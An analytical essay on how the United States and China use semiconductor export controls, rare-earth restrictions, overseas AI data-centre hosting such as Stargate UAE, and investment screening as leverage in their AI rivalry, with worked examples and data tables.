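In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained how states can use such a network as a weapon, a practice they called "weaponized interdependence". In many networks, most exchange passes through a few hubs, and a state with jurisdiction over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut off an opponent's access. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States obtained SWIFT's data to trace terrorist money, and it later helped get Iranian banks expelled from the system.

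To use a hub as leverage, a state needs legal power over it and officials who know how to use that power. The United States claims legal authority over many chips made abroad with American technology. *The geoeconomics of global semiconductor value chains* (2023) attributes this power to the position of American firms in the supply chain, the reach of American law and the cooperation of allies. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

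On this theory, economic integration can give states ways to pressure their rivals. Washington could withhold chips from China only because China had come to rely on American designs and foreign factories.

Dependence can also restrain both sides, but only under certain conditions. Suppose that a cut-off costs the rival *H* and the state that imposes it *L*, and that the rival's retaliation costs that state a further *R*. A government that values each unit of its rival's loss at *w* gains from the cut-off if

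*wH* > *L* + *R*.

Suppose *H* = 100, *L* = 20 and *w* = 0.5. If the rival can't retaliate, the government cuts it off, because *wH* = 50 is more than *L* = 20. If retaliation would cost the government 40, it holds back, because 50 is less than 20 + 40 = 60. If the government then finds other suppliers, so that retaliation would cost it only 20, it cuts off the rival, because 50 is more than 20 + 20 = 40.

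Restraint therefore requires each side to control something the other can't soon replace, and it may not last once either side starts building substitutes. It also breaks down if a government values its rival's losses enough, which is more likely when it sees the rival as a military threat. Each side must also believe that holding back will keep its supplies coming.

### The first controls and China's replies

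On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips, the equipment to make them, and supercomputers. Nvidia and other American companies objected, but the department put national security ahead of their sales.

The rule left a gap because one of its limits applied to how fast chips could exchange data with each other, so Nvidia could slow those connections and keep selling. In October 2023 the department replaced that limit with one on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rules also covered more chipmaking tools and extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop buyers from passing chips on to China. Like the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had put security ahead of sales, restricting tool exports even though their companies resisted,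 as Phenomenal World's *Strategic Interdependence* (2024) reports.

China responded by restricting mineral exports. In 2023 it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened the chip controls again, China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

Neither move made Washington retreat. One reason may be that America had other suppliers, which made *R*, as defined above, too small. In 2022 China supplied 53 per cent of America's gallium imports and 54 per cent of its germanium imports, compared with 74 per cent of its rare-earth imports.

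### 2025: chips, magnets and a truce

China found stronger leverage in April 2025, when it imposed export controls on seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, shortages forced carmakers to stop production at some plants, according to *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback* (Jackson, 2025). Each government could hurt the other, but China could do it much faster, because chip controls take years to hold back a rival's AI industry.

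Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's export limits. The Trump administration blocked sales of it to China anyway, then allowed them in the summer of 2025, with the US government to receive 15 per cent of the revenue. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the reversal to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to oppose the sales.

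Commercial interests won US approval to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China, but the Chinese government opposed the purchases. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". The word "addicted" reminded Chinese officials of the opium trade, and they told companies not to buy the H20. Phenomenal World reports that China's internet regulator later banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. Some analysts saw the refusal as a tactic to get a better chip, according to Hindustan Times' *U.S. Plans to Approve Export of Nvidia’s H200 Chip to China*.

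In the autumn both governments widened their restrictions. On 29 September the United States applied its own to any company at least half-owned by companies on its blacklists (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). Ten days later China announced that it would require a licence for magnets made anywhere in the world if certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their content. Rhodium Group doubts that Beijing could enforce this on a large scale, but selective enforcement might be threatening enough.

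On 30 October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and each side suspended its new rule for a year. This is the best evidence that dependence can restrain both governments. The United States suspended a security measure, probably more because of the damage to its manufacturers than because of anything Nvidia said. But China's April controls and the main American chip controls stayed in force. Before the meeting, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials had blocked Nvidia's attempt to sell China a slimmed-down version of Blackwell, Nvidia's best chip at the time.

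### The chips that Beijing held back

Nvidia had more success with the H200. The chip is one generation older than Blackwell, but one think tank estimated that it is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Trump approved sales to China in December 2025, after meeting Huang. Lutnick and David Sacks supported the decision as a way to let Nvidia compete with Huawei without putting China ahead. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials also hoped to slow China's push for chip independence.

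At about the same time, Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, later said Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting it.

The January 2026 rule on the H200 still imposed conditions. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists outside testing, a 25 per cent tariff on chips passing through the United States and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers. Commercial interests prevailed, but only for an older chip and with a security justification.

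Beijing then blocked most of the trade. By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Reuters found that Nvidia had delivered none, because the companies had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Lutnick told senators that China wanted investment to go to its own chip industry. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese officials also worried about hidden vulnerabilities, since the chips had to pass through American territory. Farrell and Newman's theory would predict that fear, because a state that controls a hub can monitor those who depend on it as well as cut them off.

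Nvidia eventually sold China $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. But around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, and did not explain why.

Chinese developers say repeatedly that a shortage of compute holds them back, so Beijing overrode its own companies' commercial interests by blocking imports. If it had cared only about having the best AI models next year, it would have let the chips in.

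### The tightening of late 2026

Both governments added controls in the autumn of 2026. On 16 October China proposed 40 additions to its list of export-controlled technologies, most of them in AI. Fourteen would be banned from export and 26 would need a licence. Companies must already register these exports, even though the list is not final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) interprets this requirement as a way for Beijing to collect data before it decides what to license.

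A month later Washington acted against Chinese companies that rented American chips abroad. The new rule requires a licence to supply any data centre that gives a Chinese company more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Sellers also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

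Treasury and the National Security Council directed the Commerce Department to issue this rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets that directive as a sign that the agencies disagreed. Huang had resigned days earlier over reports of an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore under investigation for smuggling chips to China. American officials suspect the executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the scandal prompted the rule. If he is right, domestic politics influenced the timing as much as any change in the rivalry did.

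The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the bank Jefferies that the rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia expected no effect on its total revenue because it had a backlog of orders for newer chips. When Nvidia can sell every chip it can get made, it loses little money by giving up a Chinese customer. When security policy prevails under these conditions, it is weaker evidence of how much commercial loss Washington would accept. Washington's choices after a fall in demand elsewhere would be better evidence.

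China threatened countermeasures but kept the truce. On 9 November, before the American rule, it had extended its pause on the newer rare earth controls to 10 January 2027. On 24 November, after the rule, it extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. The threat of retaliation had not stopped the United States from adopting the rule, but China did not retaliate immediately.

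### The Senate hearing and the chip bills

Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November with Trump's help. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Los Angeles Times, *I need to be more careful*, 2026). He blamed buyers further down a complicated supply chain and denied that Nvidia had broken export law or knowingly diverted chips.

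The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after some of its shipment inspections were blocked. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but that the company and the Justice Department were still investigating. Members of two House committees said Huang's testimony contradicted what Nvidia's general counsel had told them the day before.

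The hearing also covered lobbying. Huang confirmed giving $25 million towards Trump's White House ballroom and attending a $1 million dinner at Mar-a-Lago. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, suggested that such gifts explained why the administration had allowed the chip sales (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The gifts clearly helped Huang get access to the president. It is harder to tell whether they changed any decision, since Sacks and Lutnick had their own arguments for the sales.

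As the hearing began, congressional leaders had just agreed to put three chip bills into the annual defence bill. They were not yet law.

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would further restrict the tools that ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron can sell to China. Washington would negotiate with its allies first and then apply the controls to their companies directly.

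Nvidia had become less resistant. Three days before the hearing, it said it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its tracking software, and it signalled openness to limits on exports to American adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The toolmakers still won a concession in the Match Act. An earlier version would have stopped them from servicing restricted machines already in China, where chip factories rely on foreign maintenance, but the revised bill lets them apply for permission. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's revenue and could also retaliate by withholding minerals that toolmakers need.

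Nvidia's lobbying has therefore had limited success. The company won permission to sell China the H20 and the H200, which were both behind its best chips, but never Blackwell. These approvals also depended heavily on one president, and Congress is now trying to make them harder to repeat.

America's partners need its parts and protection, so they have much less room to refuse its demands, even when their companies lose sales. Rhodium Group reports that Huawei's attempts to sell small numbers of chips in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere also faded under the threat of an American backlash. In China, dependence on the United States has instead strengthened the case for building substitutes.

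### Did the controls make China build its own chips?

China's plans for chip self-sufficiency long predate the October 2022 controls on AI chips, so the controls can't have created the policy. China had no significant memory industry in 2015 but has since built companies that compete worldwide.

The export controls changed who bought Chinese chips. As long as Nvidia could sell freely, Chinese cloud companies had little reason to buy a weaker product, and Beijing let Nvidia take about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips. The controls gave Huawei customers who had few alternatives. When Washington later offered the H20 and the H200, Beijing held its companies back from buying them. It probably no longer expected American supplies to last, and Copeland's theory predicts that an offer of trade will do little to reassure a state with that expectation.

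Toolmakers' sales have changed in a similar way. Foreign companies sold far more to China in 2023 and early 2024, perhaps because Chinese factories were stocking up before further restrictions. Over the next seven quarters, the five largest foreign toolmakers' sales in China fell by 3 per cent a year, while those of the five largest Chinese toolmakers grew by 36 per cent a year. Foreign companies still have roughly three-quarters of the Chinese market.

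There is therefore good evidence that controls strengthened China's drive, although nobody can know what Beijing would have done without them. Whether the drive has succeeded is a separate question.

Huawei designs the Ascend chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures them with a 7-nanometre process. Smaller numbers mean newer processes. TSMC's capacity for processes below 7 nanometres is more than 11 times the total 7-nanometre capacity of Huawei and SMIC. Without the best foreign tools, SMIC can move to newer processes only if it accepts a much higher share of faulty chips.

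Rhodium Group estimates how many Ascend processors this capacity could yield in 2027:

| Case | Share of 7-nanometre capacity used for AI chips | Ascend chips in 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most pessimistic about faulty chips | 25 per cent | About 1.2 million |
| Half of the chips work | 50 per cent | More than 6 million |

Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. In the best case, Huawei would match that number two years later, with weaker chips. Huawei's flagship Ascend 910C system uses 2.5 times as much energy as a comparable Nvidia system for the same amount of computing. China has plenty of electricity, so this inefficiency matters more for exports than for data centres at home.

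Memory may be the tighter limit. The United States has banned sales of HBM to China, and Huawei will need a domestic supplier when its stockpile runs out. CXMT, the leading candidate, planned to start mass-producing HBM3, an older generation, in 2026, but hasn't shown that it can make enough. If it can't, many of the processors in the table will have no memory.

Huawei is more confident. It has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter, and DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the current model in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. DeepSeek wants those chips to run its models, but China's best developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training. Huawei's Eric Xu says Ascend outsells Nvidia in China but gave no figures, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei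 vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Outselling Nvidia there would not take very large sales, because one government or the other shuts out most of its chips. Xu concedes that each Ascend chip is less powerful than Nvidia's and that Huawei can't meet demand at home.

The controls have thus made China more determined to make its own chips while keeping it short of them. American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. For a government that wants a lead over the next few years, this is a success. Later, however, a China that makes its own chips will have less to lose from a complete break, which will leave Washington with less leverage.

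### Does TSMC protect Taiwan?

The "silicon shield" is supposed to deter China from attacking Taiwan. Capturing the factories intact wouldn't help China, because ASML and other foreign suppliers would stop servicing the machines. The United States would also have a strong economic reason to defend the island.

The absence of war since TSMC became important is weak evidence that TSMC prevented one. Beijing has claimed Taiwan since 1949, but TSMC was founded only in 1987, and China did not invade during the decades when Taiwan's chips were not yet important. A difficult sea crossing and the prospect of American intervention were apparently enough to deter it, and both still apply today.

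Export controls have also weakened the shield on the Chinese side. Since 2020 Washington has increasingly cut Chinese AI chip designers off from foreign factories. TSMC and its competitors still make processors for Chinese phones and cars, so China would lose a great deal if production stopped. But SMIC could keep making Ascend chips at least until its foreign machines needed parts, whereas Nvidia would lose most of its supply. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about relative gains might see that difference as an advantage of war.

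Dependence on TSMC has prompted subsidies that may weaken the shield on the American side too. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants and loans for chip factories, and the industry expects American capacity to triple by 2032. That projection covers all kinds of chips, so America will probably still need Taiwan for many of the most advanced ones. But as the new factories open, Washington will have less to lose if Taiwan falls, and perhaps less reason to fight for it.

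But a less dependent America would be harder to coerce. If China blockaded Taiwan today, it could threaten the supply of nearly every advanced AI chip, and an American president might accept a bad settlement to restore the supply. With factories at home, the president could hold out for longer. Moving production could therefore make American intervention less likely if Washington would defend Taiwan mainly for its chips, or more credible if mainly for its position in Asia.

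## Cloud hosting and data centres on foreign soil

A chip made in Taiwan may end up in a data centre in Abu Dhabi that American companies help to build and run. Each company involved then has some power over how the chip is used, and so does each government with authority over one of those companies. One example is Stargate UAE, a large cluster that G42, the main AI company in the United Arab Emirates, is building near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

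| Who | What they supply | What they could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Emirati government | Land, electricity and permits | Inspect or seize the site, or cut its power |
| G42 and its partners | Buildings, machines and staff | Refuse to serve a customer |
| OpenAI | Models | Withdraw them |
| The American government | Permission to export the chips | Withhold new chips, or give orders to the American companies |

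*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains why several governments can claim jurisdiction over one building. A state has authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies wherever they work. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 relies on the second principle to let American authorities make an American company hand over data it stores abroad. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter ciphertalk, recounts that in June 2025 Microsoft's French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that it couldn't guarantee that data stored in France would be kept from those authorities. China has similar laws for its own companies. Such claims to jurisdiction give a government control only if it can enforce them or the company cooperates.

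### Where the machines are and who runs them

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine how much AI compute is on each country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supplied the chips. They surveyed nine public cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, that together hold about 70 per cent of the world market. Public clouds rent computing power to outside customers, so the survey leaves out clusters that a developer builds for its own use.

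The nine providers had 225 cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of these regions, in only 33 countries, had AI chips. The United States had 26, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa. Nine of the 33 countries had chips suited to running models but not to training them.

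A count of regions doesn't show how large each one is. The United States had a fifth of the regions, but by Epoch AI's estimate almost three-quarters of recent AI compute has gone there. Ownership is also more concentrated than location. Only the United States, China and a few European countries had AI regions run by their own companies, and Nvidia supplied most of the chips everywhere.

Richardson and colleagues looked at who runs data centres outside the United States. In 2024 they used an AI tool to search for projects in 193 countries, checked the results by hand, and found 775 existing or planned projects worth $360 billion.

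| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American company | 18 per cent | 48 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Chinese company | 8 per cent | 5 per cent | Almost none |
| Another country's company, at home | 10 per cent | 11 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Another country's company, abroad | 12 per cent | Almost none | Almost none |
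| Not identified | 53 per cent | 36 per cent | 25 per cent |

They combine this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48 per cent of the remaining 46 per cent, American law could reach about 76 per cent of the total (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). The true figure could be well above or below that. American companies ran three-quarters of the investment whose operator was known, and if the same were true of the rest, the total would be about 88 per cent. But China publishes little about its data centres, so the sample probably misses many that no American company runs. The data also stop in 2024, before the largest Gulf projects.

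### Buying sovereignty

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to have AI models or compute under its own control. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes it as a range, from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. Almost every country that buys sovereign AI is near the managed interdependence end.

American companies are the main sellers of "sovereign" AI and cloud services. Nvidia's chief executive has declared that "every country needs sovereign AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth Making in the AI Race*. By late 2025, Nvidia was on course to earn $20 billion a year from selling sovereign AI (Republic of Agora, 2025). Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others offer "sovereign clouds", which range from separate software controls on an ordinary cloud to physically isolated data centres (Republic of Agora, 2025). Amazon planned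 to spend €7.8 billion on its European version.

With these products, a government can keep health records in an isolated data centre, which gives it more control over them than sending them abroad would. But Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey of what five American companies sell, finds that such products often shift dependence rather than end it. Once a country has filled a data centre with Nvidia chips and its engineers have written software for them, switching to another supplier is expensive. OpenAI's offer may improve local access to frontier models but gives the buyer no further control over the underlying systems, according to CIO Dive's summary of the survey. The more ministries and companies rely on the product, the more the country would lose if the supplier withdrew it.

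The US government encourages these sales. Its American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes ready-made packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* offers the chosen groups of companies help from American officials abroad, faster handling of export licences and referrals for finance. The government had received 78 applications by the summer of 2026. In November it chose the first 33 packages and said companies could apply from the end of the month to pursue particular foreign contracts, as 财联社's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) reports.

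According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), an American company must lead each group, no Chinese company may join, and Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of whichever company owns the model. Officials would have no reason to write such rules unless they thought large companies still had a nationality. Hardware counts as American if 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, which may be hard to show while TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan.

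Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, works through governments instead. Its members pledge to cooperate on secure supply chains, from minerals to data centres, and the UAE joined in January 2026. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the sale of sovereign AI with oil-producing countries' fight to control their own oil. However, taking over a data centre would give a host state less control than nationalising oil fields gave those countries, because the host would still need chips supplied by others.

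### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has gone further than any other middle power in hosting American AI, but it first had to give up much of its technology trade with China. G42 had long-standing Chinese ties, and American officials feared that it would pass advanced chips on to China. From October 2023 American exporters needed licences to send such chips to parts of the Middle East, ThePrint reports. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. As part of the deal, G42 agreed to remove its Chinese equipment, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board. The money was private, but the equipment condition served American security policy at least as much as it served Microsoft.

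The two governments made a similar exchange in May 2025. According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's Stargate data centres in America in return for access to Nvidia's chips. The two countries also announced a campus of up to 5 gigawatts near Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as its first gigawatt.

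*Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026) gives that price for all 5 gigawatts, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt alone. Reuters' version is more plausible, because data centres in the UAE cost an average of about $11 million a megawatt to build, which would put 5 gigawatts at around $55 billion.

Much less is running than these plans suggest. In June 2026 the first phase was expected by September, according to an article by a commercial partner of the Khaleej Times. By September, the first 200 megawatts was due at the end of the year. In late October, The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) described the progress of the first phase as unclear and everything after it as still only planned. The UAE does have smaller AI clusters in use. Khaleej Times' *AI adoption and AI transformation creating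 very strong demand for cloud adoption* (2026) describes two at the telecoms company du, one of 5.1 megawatts with about 4,000 chips and a newer one of more than 13 megawatts. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also have data centres there. The country's data centres together used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of roughly 340 megawatts.

War has changed the plans, although the first phase is going ahead. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Emirati officials now expect to spread the rest of the campus over several sites, with air defences and some underground halls. Dispersal would make the campus harder to destroy but less useful for training frontier models, because training works best when the chips are close together.

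### The price of the chips

In July 2026 the United States let the Emirati government and a list of approved companies buy advanced chips without individual licences. No other Middle Eastern state has this status, not even Israel, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The list includes eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. It also includes G42 and its subsidiary Core42, but the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) shows that their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or Washington approves them again.

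Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that Emirati officials have told the Americans that G42 plans to become a US company, mostly owned by US investors. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between the territory a data centre is on, the company that runs it and the chips inside it. The chips in Stargate UAE are already American. If G42 becomes a US company, the company running them will be American too, and only the territory will still be Emirati.

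The UAE had lobbied for easier access since the Biden administration. It succeeded after it joined the war against Iran, carried out dozens of airstrikes and intercepted hundreds of missiles. Critics in Congress also point to a $500 million deal, made four days before Trump's second inauguration, to buy 49 per cent of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. One of the buyers was Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

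The war better explains the timing in July 2026, since the cryptocurrency deal was by then a year and a half old. But the war can't explain the first chip approvals in 2025, which came before it and within months of the deal. Either way, the UAE got its chips through a bargain with a government. Nvidia had wanted to sell them earlier, but that had not been enough.

### Did hosting replace an Emirati frontier programme?

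The UAE has continued to build its own models. Cabral mentions Jais, from Core42, and K2 Think, from a university in Abu Dhabi, which the AI minister presents as something the country can export to states that can't build their own. The university released K2 Think in September 2025, four months after the campus deal, and built it on an open model from Alibaba. Even a programme meant to make the country more independent therefore relied on a Chinese company's work.

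These models are used alongside the American ones rather than competing with them for the lead. ADNOC, the state oil company, has an AI system built on a 70-billion-parameter language model and half a century of company data. Yet in November 2026 it signed a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to plan production and sales with OpenAI's most advanced models, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

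So hosting did not end the UAE's national programme but may have kept it small. A government that can buy the best American models has less reason to spend billions building an inferior one. However, the UAE needed American permission to buy enough chips for a frontier model, so we can't tell whether it lost interest in competing or never had the means. The best evidence would be how it divides Stargate's chips once they are running. If Emirati developers could have as many as they wanted but asked for few, hosting would look like a real substitute for building frontier models.

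### France and Saudi Arabia

France has hosted American clouds for years and still backs its own developer, Mistral, including through data centres that the French state investment bank is building with MGX. Hosting seems to have strengthened the French wish for independence because it made French data subject to American law. Microsoft's testimony to the French Senate gave Mistral's supporters a stronger argument than any comparison of models could.

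But France wants a reliable supplier more than it wants to overtake the United States, and a policy of independence has drawbacks. *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (Barczentewicz, 2026) calls European digital sovereignty a trap. The gap between frontier systems and the next-best ones is widening, so a country that shuts out American suppliers may have to use much weaker AI.

Saudi Arabia is pursuing a strategy closer to the UAE's but is further behind. Khaleej Times' *UAE, Saudi Arabia to add up to 3GW of data centre power* (2026) reports forecasts by the rating agency S&P that HUMAIN, the kingdom's AI company, could have up to 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and more than 6 by 2034, with most of the growth late in the decade. Saudi Arabia was one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators. It had therefore kept a choice of suppliers that the UAE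 later gave up, but it lacks the UAE's access to chips.

### Seizing the machines or switching them off

A host government can seize a foreign-owned data centre on its soil. The owner would lose billions of dollars' worth of equipment, and the host government would have a working cluster within days if the staff cooperated. That threat should make an American company, and perhaps the US government, careful about offending the host government.

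Chips seized by a host state lose their value quickly. Hawkins and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a frontier model doubles about every six months. If that continued, a cluster just large enough to train a frontier model when seized would have a sixteenth of the necessary compute two years later. The host would also lose access to new chips, and probably to the spare parts and software updates that keep the old ones useful. Seizure makes most sense for a state that needs a lot of compute immediately and doesn't expect to need its suppliers again.

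A supplier can switch off a model or cloud service at once, as the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed. It can also refuse maintenance, which would do harm more slowly. Refusing new chips might take years to have an effect, but it is the easiest threat to repeat. Because G42's approval has an expiry date, Washington can make new demands without taking anything away.

The supplier usually has the better position, because it can replace one host more easily than the host can replace it. S&P expects the UAE and Saudi Arabia together to add 2 to 3 gigawatts by 2030, less than 2 per cent of the world's total. Losing that capacity would be expensive for American companies but wouldn't stop them from training frontier models at home. The UAE will have a stronger position if the 5-gigawatt campus is ever finished.

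*Programmable Sovereignty* proposes that countries that can't afford independence pool a small amount of compute under their own control, enough to keep essential services running and to make dependence on foreigners reversible. This reserve would be far too small for a race to the frontier, but it would make a threat to cut off service less frightening.

### Chinese clouds abroad and Chinese tenants

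Chinese cloud companies have a much smaller presence abroad than American ones. Richardson and colleagues found eight countries in which Chinese companies were the only identified operators, compared with 26 for American companies. Those eight were mostly in Africa, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal, and in South Asia. Outside China, Chinese companies had almost no part in data centres built for AI, and every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American designs.

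Chinese developers have also rented computing power in foreign data centres. A developer that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips into China could, for example, rent them in Malaysia, train a model there and take it back to China. The American rule of November 2026 was meant to end this. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that data centres must now investigate whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Washington has thus made foreign data centre operators responsible for enforcing its policy, and its power over them comes only from the chips, regardless of who owns the data centre.

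### Does hosting weaken the motive to compete?

Hosting probably weakens middle powers' ambition to lead in AI a little. It lets them use frontier models without building any, which makes a national frontier programme harder to justify. Few of them could have competed for first place anyway. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* goes further and argues that no country can be self-sufficient. But neither the UAE nor France has stopped developing models, and both have a reason to continue for as long as a foreign government can cut them off. At most, hosting has reduced an ambition to lead that was never very realistic.

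The United States and China host little of each other's AI, so the argument barely applies to them directly. They are tied indirectly through Chinese tenants of data centres in third countries, but this did not calm the rivalry. American officials treated the arrangement as a loophole in their export controls and moved to close it. The two states have also come to compete over third countries, since one stated purpose of the American export packages is to reduce the world's dependence on technology from America's adversaries.

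Hosting may also help the leading American companies to race faster. Projects with a capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts are waiting for connections to the American grid, and a new AI campus can wait years. In the UAE, state-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, so a developer may get electricity sooner in Abu Dhabi than in Virginia. On S&P's forecast, though, the Gulf will provide too little capacity before 2030 to change the overall pace much.

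Foreign sites would be less of an obstacle if Washington decided to slow its companies down. Richardson and colleagues suggest that the companies running data centres could record how customers use compute and enforce rules on those customers. American law could apply to American operators abroad, so moving a training run to one of their data centres in the Gulf would not put it out of reach, although the host government might object. Such a rule would not cover Chinese companies' data centres in China, and an American president who feared a Chinese lead would still have the same reason not to adopt it.

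## How governments have restricted cross-border investment in AI

The United States and China now both screen AI investment, which means they review investment entering or leaving the country and can block it. Investment screening is the most direct test of whether capital ties restrain states, because if shared profits restrained rivalry, a government would hesitate to stop its own investors from buying into a rival's AI companies.

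### Whose money Washington accepts

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. It can demand changes to deals, and the president can block them. CFIUS dealt mainly with takeovers until August 2018, when a new law let it also review some minority stakes in technology companies, including the kind that venture capital funds buy in start-ups.

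Chinese investors hurried to complete deals before the law passed. The Star's *Chinese tech investors flee Silicon Valley as Trump tightens scrutiny* (2019) reports that Chinese venture funding in American start-ups reached a record $3 billion in 2018, then nearly stopped. AI was one of these investors' preferred fields. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that a fifth of the top American AI start-ups had at least one Chinese investor.

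Washington therefore cut Chinese investment in American AI start-ups when it was at its peak, which counts against the idea that capital restrains governments. But even at its peak the investment was small. By CSET's count, Chinese investors made up only 5 per cent of all investors in those start-ups. Funding rounds that included at least one of them supplied about $3 billion of the $21 billion raised, and much of that $3 billion may have come from other investors in the same rounds. American founders could probably replace the Chinese money easily.

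Chinese investment in the United States has kept falling across the whole economy. S&P Global (2026) counts $26.1 billion of private equity and venture investment from mainland China and Hong Kong in 2021 and $6 billion in 2025. A lawyer who works on such deals blames tighter screening. Beijing also contributed to the longer decline. In 2017 it tightened controls on money leaving China, and Rhodium Group finds that Chinese direct investment in the United States then fell back to its pre-2014 level.

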